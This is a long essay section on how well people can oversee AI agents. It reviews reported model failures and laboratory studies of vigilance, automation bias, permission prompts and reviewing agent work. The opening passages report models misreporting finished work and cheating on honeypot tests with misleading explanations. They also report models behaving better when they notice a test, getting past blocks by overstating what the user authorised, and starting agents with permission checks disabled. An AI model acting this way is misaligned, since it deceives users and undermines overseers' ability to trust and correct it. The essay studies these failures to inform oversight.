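The same card describes how the model behaved when Anthropic's staff used it. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the card, reports that Anthropic identified six recurring patterns of failure from 886 sessions. The model presented guesses as facts and skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort. When a model skips a check, its summary can describe every step accurately and still be wrong about the result.

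Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, released in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has finished a task or to invent material it never received. But it is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When its operating instructions call for a statement it knows to be false, it complies more often if it judges the harm to be small. Those instructions usually come from the business that deploys the agent, so a shop's assistant could mislead a customer without making a mistake.

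Testing for invented material is fairly simple. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for an earlier model, describes tests that leave out an input or a tool and check whether the model acts as if it were there. The agent in the earlier flight-booking example would have failed such a test, because it described a page it never saw.

Even a simple rate depends on how the tester counts. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement first gave the model's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) as 4.2%. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that the figure had changed to 2% by the end of the afternoon. The rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. Sol's rate thus went from about three times Astra's to nearly five times, though neither model had changed. OpenAI said it had made fixes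 so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate.

### A shortcut that almost passed

Some of the best evidence on undisclosed shortcuts comes from outside the AI companies. In November 2026, peralice tested models on honeypots, which are tasks that contain a tempting way to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). Fable 5.2 cheated least, in about 10% of runs on average, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at about 30%.

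An automated grader correctly marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, but the model's explanations were so convincing that peralice at first took the marks for grader errors, which made the result look even better. A closer look showed that the model had described its solutions with slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference changed what the code did.

This reviewer had built the test, knew that cheating was possible and had a warning from the grader, but still almost believed the model. A customer reading the same explanation would have had none of those advantages. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls all of it very tentative, so the rates deserve less weight than this episode.

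When people can't check an agent's report, challenging it to see whether the agent stands by it can make the work worse. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) documents agents that damage correct work after somebody wrongly accuses them of a mistake. If an agent changes its answer when challenged, the first answer may still have been right, and the second may be worse.

### What a finished paper leaves out

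The gap between how convincing work looks and how well it is supported is especially wide in research. Some agents now choose a question, run experiments on a computer and write up the results as a scientific paper. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed such systems in August 2026 and recorded what a reviewer can inspect for each. Of 24 systems that can be run, 20 (83%) have publicly released code, but only 9 (38%) have released execution traces or random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices), which a reviewer would need to reproduce a run. The same number include an explanation of how they checked that a finding was new.

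Ding and colleagues point out that a well-written paper may compare its method with a weak rival, cite a source that doesn't exist or report only the best of many attempts. The last problem is particularly hard to see. Suppose an agent tries twenty variations of a method, none of which helps, and each has a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck. The chance that at least one looks successful is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the agent writes up that one and leaves out the rest, a reviewer can read the code line by line, run it with the same seed and get exactly the published number. To detect the problem, the reviewer would need a record of all twenty attempts.

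Nine of the systems run in a closed loop, where the results of one experiment determine the next without a person stepping in. Seven of them rerun experiments mechanically, and for an eighth only its creators vouch for the check. The only system with an outside check on its results, CAMEO, predates agents built on language models. The survey's two coders agreed less often about autonomy, novelty and the selection of results than about which files a system releases, so the code and trace figures are more reliable than the others.

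A real reference that doesn't support the claim is much harder to spot than an invented one, because a reviewer has to read it and know the field rather than just search for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which participants used Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific problems. One problem involved viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 of the 16 people who worked on it said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report had so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic described "subtle yet pervasive" failures of judgment, in which the model cited literature of only shallow relevance and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

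### Correct work that nobody wanted

Tests are weakest when the agent's work is right but the principal still objects, though developers do report some tendencies. In OpenAI's coding tests, GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user intended more than GPT-5.5 did. While monitoring Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases where the model got around a block, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, and very rare cases where it started other agents with their permission checks switched off. In every case, the model was trying to finish the user's task.

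Anthropic puts these cases at less than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single response from the model, and a long task can take hundreds. If each task takes a hundred, a rate just under 0.01% could affect almost 1% of tasks. The figure also excludes any cases the monitoring missed.

Whether an act counts as a fault can depend entirely on whom the agent is acting for. Snorkel AI removed five tasks from the scores of one programming test because agents had copied the fix from a newer release of the same software. This is cheating on a test of programming skill, but a company with a broken program might welcome the copied fix, or might have a legal reason to avoid that release. The code would be identical in each case, so inspecting it could not show whether the agent had done something wrong.

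### Tasks with known answers

Benchmark designers need to be able to tell whether work is correct, so they choose tasks for which they have an answer or can write a program that recognises one. But people often delegate work for which nobody has the answer yet. Benchmark scores also leave out errors that the testers lacked the outside knowledge to recognise, and unwanted work unless someone specified in advance what was wanted.

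Models can also recognise that they are being tested. When peralice added a line to one honeypot saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Anthropic looks for this awareness with tools that read its models' internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of the transcripts from Mythos 5.2's behavioural audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic does little to estimate what the models would otherwise have chosen, and cheema objects that readers therefore can't adjust the results. If models behave better when they notice a test, the published rates of cheating and false reporting are too low.

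OpenAI made a related concession six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), when it added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The harm from a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries also depends on how many of them people believe, which these tests don't measure.

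## Laboratory experiments on people who monitor or take advice from automation

Psychologists have studied how well people notice rare faults since the Second World War, when British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay kept missing German submarines on their radar screens. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the airmen had extensive training and strong reasons to pay attention, but they missed more the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

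### Mackworth's clock

In Mackworth's experiment, volunteers watched a pointer move around a plain white surface, one step a second. They had to report when it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or in 1% of its movements. The skips were easy to see, but accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Later experiments with many other tasks found the same decline, which was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes.

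In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the remedies Mackworth tried. A half-hour break restored performance completely. Telling some volunteers to expect more skips after an hour, when an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone, made no difference. Others had to listen for a telephone, and they did much better after a single call, an hour in, that encouraged them to try harder. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the research since Mackworth, counts the call as a useful interruption and reports that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

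Researchers still disagree about why people report less as time passes. Many use signal detection theory, which separates a watcher's sensitivity (how well they can tell a signal from the background) from their criterion (how sure they must be before they report one). A watcher whose sensitivity falls confuses signals with the background more often. One who becomes more cautious reports fewer real signals but also raises fewer false alarms, and many experiments show this pattern. *The vigilance decrement* adds a third possibility, that people sometimes stop looking for a while, which also reduces both correct reports and false alarms. An employer can ask a cautious watcher to report doubtful cases, but this doesn't help with signals that appear while the watcher isn't looking.

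### The tasks that automation leaves

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, applied this research to factories and cockpits. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes both watching and taking over harder.

Taking over from automation requires skill, which fades without practice, and a sense of what the process is doing at that moment. Operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has only been watching and must suddenly act has had no such preparation. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than on an ordinary day.

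An alarm can monitor an automated system, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log so that they pay attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

When a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't check those decisions one by one and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The problem is smaller for people who delegate work they could do themselves, like the family with the aquarium sum.

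Bainbridge reasoned from other people's research and from experience of industry, and some of the claims are too strong. For example, Bainbridge writes that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Mackworth's volunteers got worse in that time, but they still caught most of the skips. The point about skill has held up better as an argument. The most reliable systems seldom need a person to step in, so they may need the most spending on that person's training.

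### Watching while doing something else

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss automation failures. Forty people used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

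After about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. The steady record seems to have been enough to make them look less often.

The effect disappeared when monitoring was people's only task. They then caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. So they could see the failures, but they looked elsewhere when they also had to manage steering and fuel. People who hand a task to an AI agent and turn to other work are in the same position as the participants who did badly.

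### Following the computer against the gauges

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they also watched a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button in response to 100 events over eight trials of about eight minutes each. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges never were.

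The aid gave no prompt during six events and gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions. Failing to respond to an event because the aid gave no prompt is an error of omission, and following a wrong instruction when other information contradicts it is an error of commission.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed when the aid was silent (out of 6) | 2.44 | 0.18 |
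| Wrong instructions followed (out of 6) | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses when the aid was right (out of 88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses overall (out of 100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. They also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. They still did better overall, because the aid gained them about eleven correct responses when it was right and lost them about six when it was wrong. The aid could still do more harm than good if one of those six errors were serious, such as shutting down an engine.

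The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%. They still relied on the aid when the gauges showed that it was wrong.

Students taking part for course credit have little reason to try hard, but professional pilots have also acted on false warnings. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning display falsely indicated an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire, yet virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that leaving the engine running would be safer.

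Pilots' memories of what they checked are not reliable either. In a 1998 experiment, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots were likely to "remember" seeing expected signs that had not been there. The pilots were in a simulator, with no passengers at risk, and some might have checked more carefully in a real flight. But the results make it hard to trust a professional who says afterwards that they looked at the evidence before agreeing with the machine.

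### Fewer errors, and fewer of them caught

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes the experiment that started this line of research, in which Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

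Mackworth's volunteers had only a moment to see each skip. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in a search experiment, the image stays on the screen until the viewer moves on. This is closer to reviewing an agent's finished work, and people still miss rare targets even though they could have kept looking.

Much of the effect seems to come from caution. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people found 58% of targets that appeared in half the images and 40% of targets that appeared in a tenth. Their false alarms also fell, from about 2% to 0.4%. Signal detection theory measures sensitivity as d′, the distance between what a signal and the background look like to the viewer, in standard deviations:

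d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The average rates give a d′ of about 2.3 when targets were common and 2.4 when they were rare, so people could tell targets from other objects about equally well in both cases. When targets were rare, though, people needed stronger evidence before reporting one. Some misses have a simpler cause. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) explains that people who repeatedly answer "nothing there" can get into the habit of giving that answer too quickly.

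People therefore catch a smaller share of a more reliable system's errors, but fewer errors may still get through in total. Suppose an agent does 10,000 tasks and its reviewer behaves like the people in the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues. If half the tasks contain an error, the reviewer misses 350 of the 5,000 errors. If 1% do, the reviewer misses 30 of 100. The agent makes 50 times fewer errors in the second case, but the number missed falls only about twelvefold. The model by Huang and colleagues predicted a similar pattern for workers who calculate whether a check is worth the effort, but Wolfe and colleagues found it in people who had no such calculation to make.

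People may miss very rare targets even more often. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches. The searches came from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, so low expectations of seeing them may not explain the whole gap.

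Few experiments can test rare failures, so researchers make failures common. The aid in the experiment by Skitka and colleagues failed twelve times in a little over an hour. People who work with a good agent for months will see failures far less often, so they may well miss a larger share of them than participants do in experiments.

### Attempts to make people check

In a second experiment that Skitka reports, the simplest remedy, telling people to check, did little to reduce errors. In that experiment, 144 students did a similar task, some alone and some in pairs. Some were told that they could verify the computer's instructions and others that they must. For half of the students, the word "Verify" also appeared with every instruction. Requiring verification, showing the prompt and adding a second person each made no significant difference to either kind of error.

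One lesson did help students follow fewer wrong instructions. It taught them that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what the two kinds of error are, and how to avoid them. These students followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, against 3.84 for students with the ordinary training. That is a reduction of a third, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for a few minutes of teaching. But they missed just as many events when the computer was silent, since there was then no instruction for them to doubt.

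The best-known synthesis of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), is more pessimistic. It concludes that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners, that automation bias also appears in teams, and that attention is central to both problems. It also concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Even the students who had the lesson followed more than two-fifths of the wrong instructions, so the lesson did not prevent the bias, but a warning that describes the mistake can evidently reduce it.

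Mosier and colleagues found that making airline pilots accountable for their work had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers made this comparison after the experiment and had not assigned anyone to feel that way. Careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel responsible, so an employer can't count on getting the same result by requiring a signature.

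Vigilance research offers some support for having people practice with frequent failures. According to the National Academies, several experiments found that people who trained with many signals did better afterwards than people who trained with few, even when signals then became rare. Such practice teaches people to expect more failures than ordinary use of a reliable system would.

Airports try to maintain that expectation on the job. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, then tells the screener that the weapon was a test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that planted cases reduce the effect of rarity, which earlier researchers had found hard to reduce. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planting cases was no better at finding targets than having two people look at every image. Both can be true, since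 planted cases may help a lone screener, but no more than a second screener would.

Bainbridge had warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting it. Telling people at once which cases were tests should prevent some of this loss of trust. Even if planted errors don't make reviewers more attentive, a principal can count how many a reviewer finds to learn the reviewer's detection rate, at least for the kinds of errors planted.

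Another approach is to have people decide before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. In one design, people gave their own answer first and could then revise it. In others, they had to wait for the advice or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's advice and an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who decide first also have to do the work themselves, which removes much of the reason to delegate.

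### Explanations and joint performance

Explaining an AI's answers may not help people catch its errors. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested this on law-school admission questions and on judging whether reviews were positive. They chose AI systems about as accurate as the participants so that each could correct the other's mistakes. People did better with the AI's help than without it, but explanations did not improve their results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. A reason for a wrong answer can be as persuasive as a reason for a right one, particularly to someone who has not looked at the problem independently.

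*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on whether people and AI do better together. It combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

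Vaccaro and colleagues compared each combination of a person and an AI with whichever did better alone, so a loss doesn't necessarily mean that the AI made the person worse. If a person is right 80% of the time, an AI 90% and the pair 86%, the result counts as a loss even though the AI helped the person. Combinations gained when people alone did better than the AI, and lost when the AI alone did better. They also lost in tasks that involved making a decision, and did significantly better in tasks that involved creating something.

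A person working with an AI needs to recognize its mistakes for the pair to outperform the better of the two, and this is harder when the AI knows more than the person. People overrule some correct answers and accept some wrong ones, so as AI surpasses people at more tasks, routine human approval could lower average accuracy. But most of these experiments counted every error equally. A reviewer who wrongly rejects a few good answers might still be worth having if they also prevent an irreversible purchase, deletion or message.

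## Experiments with people who oversee AI agents

When an agent asks for permission, its user has to judge a single action, usually in the middle of other work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that tested how well people do this. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because the researchers had changed only the displayed text.

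The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Anthropic ran the same commands through a classifier that allows or blocks an agent's actions without asking the user, and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked 6 that it had allowed, so both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110.

A human reviewer and the classifier together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only slightly more than the 89.0% the classifier would have stopped alone. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed, so both seem to have had trouble with some of the same kinds of commands.

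Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue probably explains some of the difference, since vigilance falls consistently in other experiments, but not necessarily all of it. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures describe different people. Someone who approves everything at a glance gets through more prompts, and might have missed an early command too.

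Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers blocked safe commands. Without that figure, nobody can measure how well they distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones, or tell whether they failed to recognise the danger or never read the command. The rate of blocking safe commands matters for the classifier too, because a classifier that blocked every command would have stopped all 1,053. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary work. If the testers also blocked about 3% of safe commands, the 5% of dangerous commands they blocked late in a session was hardly better than blocking at random.

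The testers also had less reason than most users to read carefully, because the code wasn't theirs and deleting files in a study environment does little harm. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic chose the commands, and the ones it considered dangerous probably resemble those it built its classifier to catch. It published the results to explain why it was making the classifier the default in place of permission prompts, so it had an interest in the outcome.

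These objections affect the size of the gap more than its existence. With 1,053 testers, chance could plausibly have shifted the human rate by only about two percentage points either way. If people protecting their own files caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve 59% of them. Someone about to change a company's live systems might catch even more, and Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions in such cases.

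### Coming back to a finished task

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied people who return to an agent to check its work. They ran three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology company, and the aquarium errand came from the first. Participants in that study also asked the agent to put a pizza in an online basket and to list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site. The pizza task went wrong in one of nine completed attempts and the tuna task in five of ten, mostly because the agent never scrolled to the appetiser section. Across the three tasks, 16 of 31 attempts ended in a wrong result, even though participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again.

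Participants could check the agent's full trace, but many found it long and repetitive. Some looked mainly at the final answer, and others opened the trace only if something in the answer seemed odd. The researchers therefore designed three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation display gave a short written justification with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions.

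In the second study, twelve people used all three displays to judge finished answers. They could also say they didn't have enough information, which counted as correct on some tasks.

| Display | Right responses to wrong answers | Right responses to correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6.5 minutes |
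| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 8.7 minutes |

Participants did best with the specification, but they also took longest with it. Each display was tested on different tasks, however, and those for the specification may have been easier. When the answers were wrong, the best display led to only six more correct judgements than the worst.

Participants' explanations are more informative than the scores. When participants accepted a wrong answer, the reason they gave most often was that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Finding the aquarium's prices and multiplying them by the number of visits is a sensible way to compare tickets, but a summary of those steps looks the same whether the agent read the child's price or guessed it. A flowchart also doesn't show whether the price was read or guessed.

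Some participants also compared the agent's route with the one they would have taken, and were reassured when it was familiar. Others were reassured by the amount of evidence shown. However, one participant pointed out that a user can check the path the agent took but not the sources it never opened.

Hiding the process didn't solve the problem. People who used the specification found it hard to follow without knowing what the agent had done, and they went back to the full trace more often than with the other displays.

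### A clearer display and the same number of errors

For the third study, the researchers combined the full trace with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each requirement had a tick, a question mark or a cross, and clicking it showed the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

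The table gives differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The counts of wrong answers caught are calculated from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published.

| | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
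| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 (54%) | 13 of 24 (54%) | – |
| Time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when missing a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

People caught the same number of wrong answers with the new display as with the ordinary trace. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people rejected with the ordinary trace but accepted with the new display. People found errors faster with the new display, but when they missed one, they were more confident that the answer was right.

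The ticks may explain some of that confidence. The researchers prepared the display by hand and marked a requirement as met whenever the agent reported meeting it, even if the report was false. A participant could see a green tick next to a step that had failed. People also tended to check what was easy, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere.

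A study of twelve people can reveal problems that a designer hadn't thought of, but it can't measure a detection rate precisely. Even if all 24 judgements of wrong answers were independent, detecting 13 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 72%. The new display could be considerably better or worse than the old one without the study showing it. The interval for speed includes the possibility of no effect, and the interval for confidence only just excludes it.

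The 54% is probably higher than the rate in ordinary use. Participants knew their job was to judge the answers, and many used the browser to do the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't go to such trouble in everyday life.

### When the right answer changes

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had trouble deciding what counted as an error, because participants changed their requests as they went along. Some added dishes to an order after seeing the menu. One noticed that the agent had found five of the six tuna recipes and decided this was "probably good enough".

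In the aquarium errand, three people noticed that ticket prices varied from day to day. One wanted the calculation to use the average price, another the highest price and the third the weekend price. None of them could have specified this at the start, because they didn't yet know that prices varied. Another person might never notice the variation and be content with whichever price the agent chose.

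The agent's assumptions could depend on the layout of a web page. It assumed that the family lived in Washington State when it looked up a children's museum, which lists all its prices together. For the aquarium, where residents must tick a box to see their price, it assumed they lived elsewhere. A reviewer who knew where the family lived could correct either assumption, but an automated check without that information could not.

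### Approving the plan

People can review an agent's plan before it acts. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks of varying risk, such as booking a flight and making a credit card payment. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step in a simulation, and people could take part at both stages. This worked well when the plan was good and people stepped in during execution where necessary. But plans that only seemed plausible easily misled people into trusting the agent. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues summarize the result by saying that taking part in planning did not give people appropriate trust.

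This is the same weakness that the flowchart had, in a larger study and at an earlier stage.

A more detailed plan can at least prompt more questions. In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) had 16 developers plan two new features for a bookmark manager whose code they had never seen. The developers planned one feature with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex and the other with Waypoint, which separates a plan into assumptions, decisions and tests that a developer can question one by one. They spent an average of 18.0 minutes on review and revision with Waypoint, compared with 8.2 without it. With Waypoint, they also made 20 requests for tests or evidence, compared with 6, and 15 corrections to what the program should do, compared with 7.

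Afterwards, they were more willing to let the agent carry out the Waypoint plan unaided (3.9 against 3.4 on a five-point scale), and 15 of the 16 felt they understood it better. But their quiz scores did not differ significantly. The quiz had only three questions, so it could have missed a real improvement. Felder and colleagues planted no errors in the plans, so they can't say whether the extra ten minutes helped anyone catch one.

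The researchers did check whether the agents followed the developers' requests. Agents followed 31 of the 33 assessable requests that developers had added to Waypoint plans, but only 11 of 18 in the ordinary plans. Most of the omissions were tests or final checks. In one case, the agent finished the database work and stopped, leaving out the planned web and mobile parts. That version still passed every test the researchers had written for the feature, so someone who had read and approved the plan and looked at the test results would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

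Interviews with ten other software practitioners suggest how this could happen at work. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they expected to inspect the code later or could undo the change. Another barely read the finished code because the plan had already covered it. Either habit is reasonable if the other check takes place, but a team with both habits may not properly check the plan or the code.

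### Making people answerable

*When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports six experiments, with 1,370 people, on whether people check an AI's work more carefully when they have to justify their decisions. In the first, participants imagined working for a marketing agency and reviewed four social media posts written by an AI. Two posts contradicted the client's instructions, one by claiming that a shop was open around the clock and the other by offering free shipping on every order. Some participants read that they must verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. Others read that a basic check was enough and that no manager would look.

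People who felt less accountable reported more complacency, and those who did were more likely to accept the false posts. Each extra point on the complacency scale was associated with 60% to 75% higher odds of accepting one. A second experiment found a similar pattern among 160 retail workers, who reviewed a summary of customer feedback that included praise nobody had given. A third experiment, which used an email that misstated the terms of a car sale, also found this pattern.

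In an article for the website SERVSIG, Kunz and Le call missing accountability the primary driver of complacency, but the results support a weaker claim. In those three experiments, accountability had no significant direct effect on whether people accepted false material. It was linked to acceptance only through self-reported complacency, and the link was small. A one-point drop in felt accountability raised the odds of acceptance by between 11% and 17% through complacency. Felt accountability explained no more than about 15% of the differences in complacency in any of the six experiments.

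The analysis also loses much of the benefit of random assignment. Le and Kunz randomly assigned people to high or low accountability, but their main calculations use how accountable each person said they felt. Conscientious people may feel more accountable and also check more, whatever a manager tells them. Mosier and colleagues' comparison of airline pilots had the same problem, and in their experiment the accountability instruction itself made no significant difference.

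The other three experiments examined working conditions. How accountable people felt mattered most for their complacency when the task was complex and the workload heavy. Complacent people were less willing to check the AI's output when they worked in a team than when they worked alone, perhaps because they expected somebody else to catch mistakes. More complacent people were also more likely to accept a faulty letter when they expected the company to judge them on following procedure, but not when they expected to be judged on results.

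That last finding is a useful warning to organisations that count a completed checklist as oversight. But participants only read about their busy day, their team and their manager. None of them had other customers waiting or could lose a job. The experiments show what people do when they imagine such pressures, and people may act differently under real ones.

### What expertise adds

Expertise helps with errors that require outside knowledge, but less than one might expect. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 designers, product managers, engineers and data scientists at a technology company 30 minutes with a coding agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. A large company had used the same task to assess job applicants.

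The data did not record who had left, a fact stated in the written brief, so participants had to construct a stand-in. The agent's default way of doing this was circular, an error researchers call label leakage. For example, it might label everyone who works very long hours as likely to leave, then "predict" that label from their working hours. The model would seem extremely accurate, but its results would provide no information about who leaves.

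Of the 15 participants who produced a model, 11 had this flaw in theirs, and none of the 11 noticed it, including four experts. Two participants had their agents review the work. One had agents criticise each other, and the other asked whether the result met the requirements. Both ended up with a complete report and a circular model.

Experts scored 51% on average for understanding what they had built, and novices 22%. But novices' reports were about 15 percentage points more complete, because experts spent more of the half hour exploring the data and questioning the agent. Expertise alone wasn't enough, since three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding. The low scorers had mostly let the agent work on its own. The time limit may partly explain the trade-off between understanding and completeness, because careful experts might have finished in a longer session.

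People who trusted AI more at the start were more confident in the result afterwards (a rank correlation of 0.68), but their reports were no more complete or valid. One designer knew little about data science and had little trust in AI. This distrust made them uncomfortable but did not enable them to check the work: "cannot really pick out issues, but I will keep reading".

The same 20 people then reviewed a flawed plan and a flawed report without an AI. More than half noticed most of the mistakes stated openly in the text. For example, 70% objected that an analysis of who uses a piece of software had excluded everyone who didn't use it. Hardly anyone found mistakes that required comparing a claim with the evidence. Nobody noticed that one passage explained what a negative correlation would mean when the correlation beside it was −0.005, which is practically zero.

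### Learning how far to trust an agent

People could compensate for weak checking if they learned where an agent tends to fail. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested how well people learn this. Their 240 participants worked through grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images with what appeared to be one AI. The researchers had scripted its answers to fix its accuracy for each kind of task. Across 7,200 trials, participants estimated that accuracy and decided whether to accept the AI's answer or act on their own.

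Bayes' rule specifies how far each new observation should move a belief. Suppose a user expects the AI to be right 80% of the time and holds this belief as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers, eight of them right. The user then sees ten more answers, five of them right. That makes 13 right out of 20, so the user should now expect 65%. People in the experiment changed their beliefs about half as much as the rule required, which would leave this user at 72.5%.

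Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Those who ended one task with an estimate ten points higher started the next with an estimate three or four points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational response, but some carry-over seems sensible when the same system does both tasks, because a generally capable model may be good at both. It will mislead people, though, when performance varies as sharply between fields as it did in the tests of document editing.

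The participants also received feedback on the AI's answers. A family that never learns whether the annual passes saved money gets no such feedback, so people who delegate may correct their beliefs even more slowly than the participants did.

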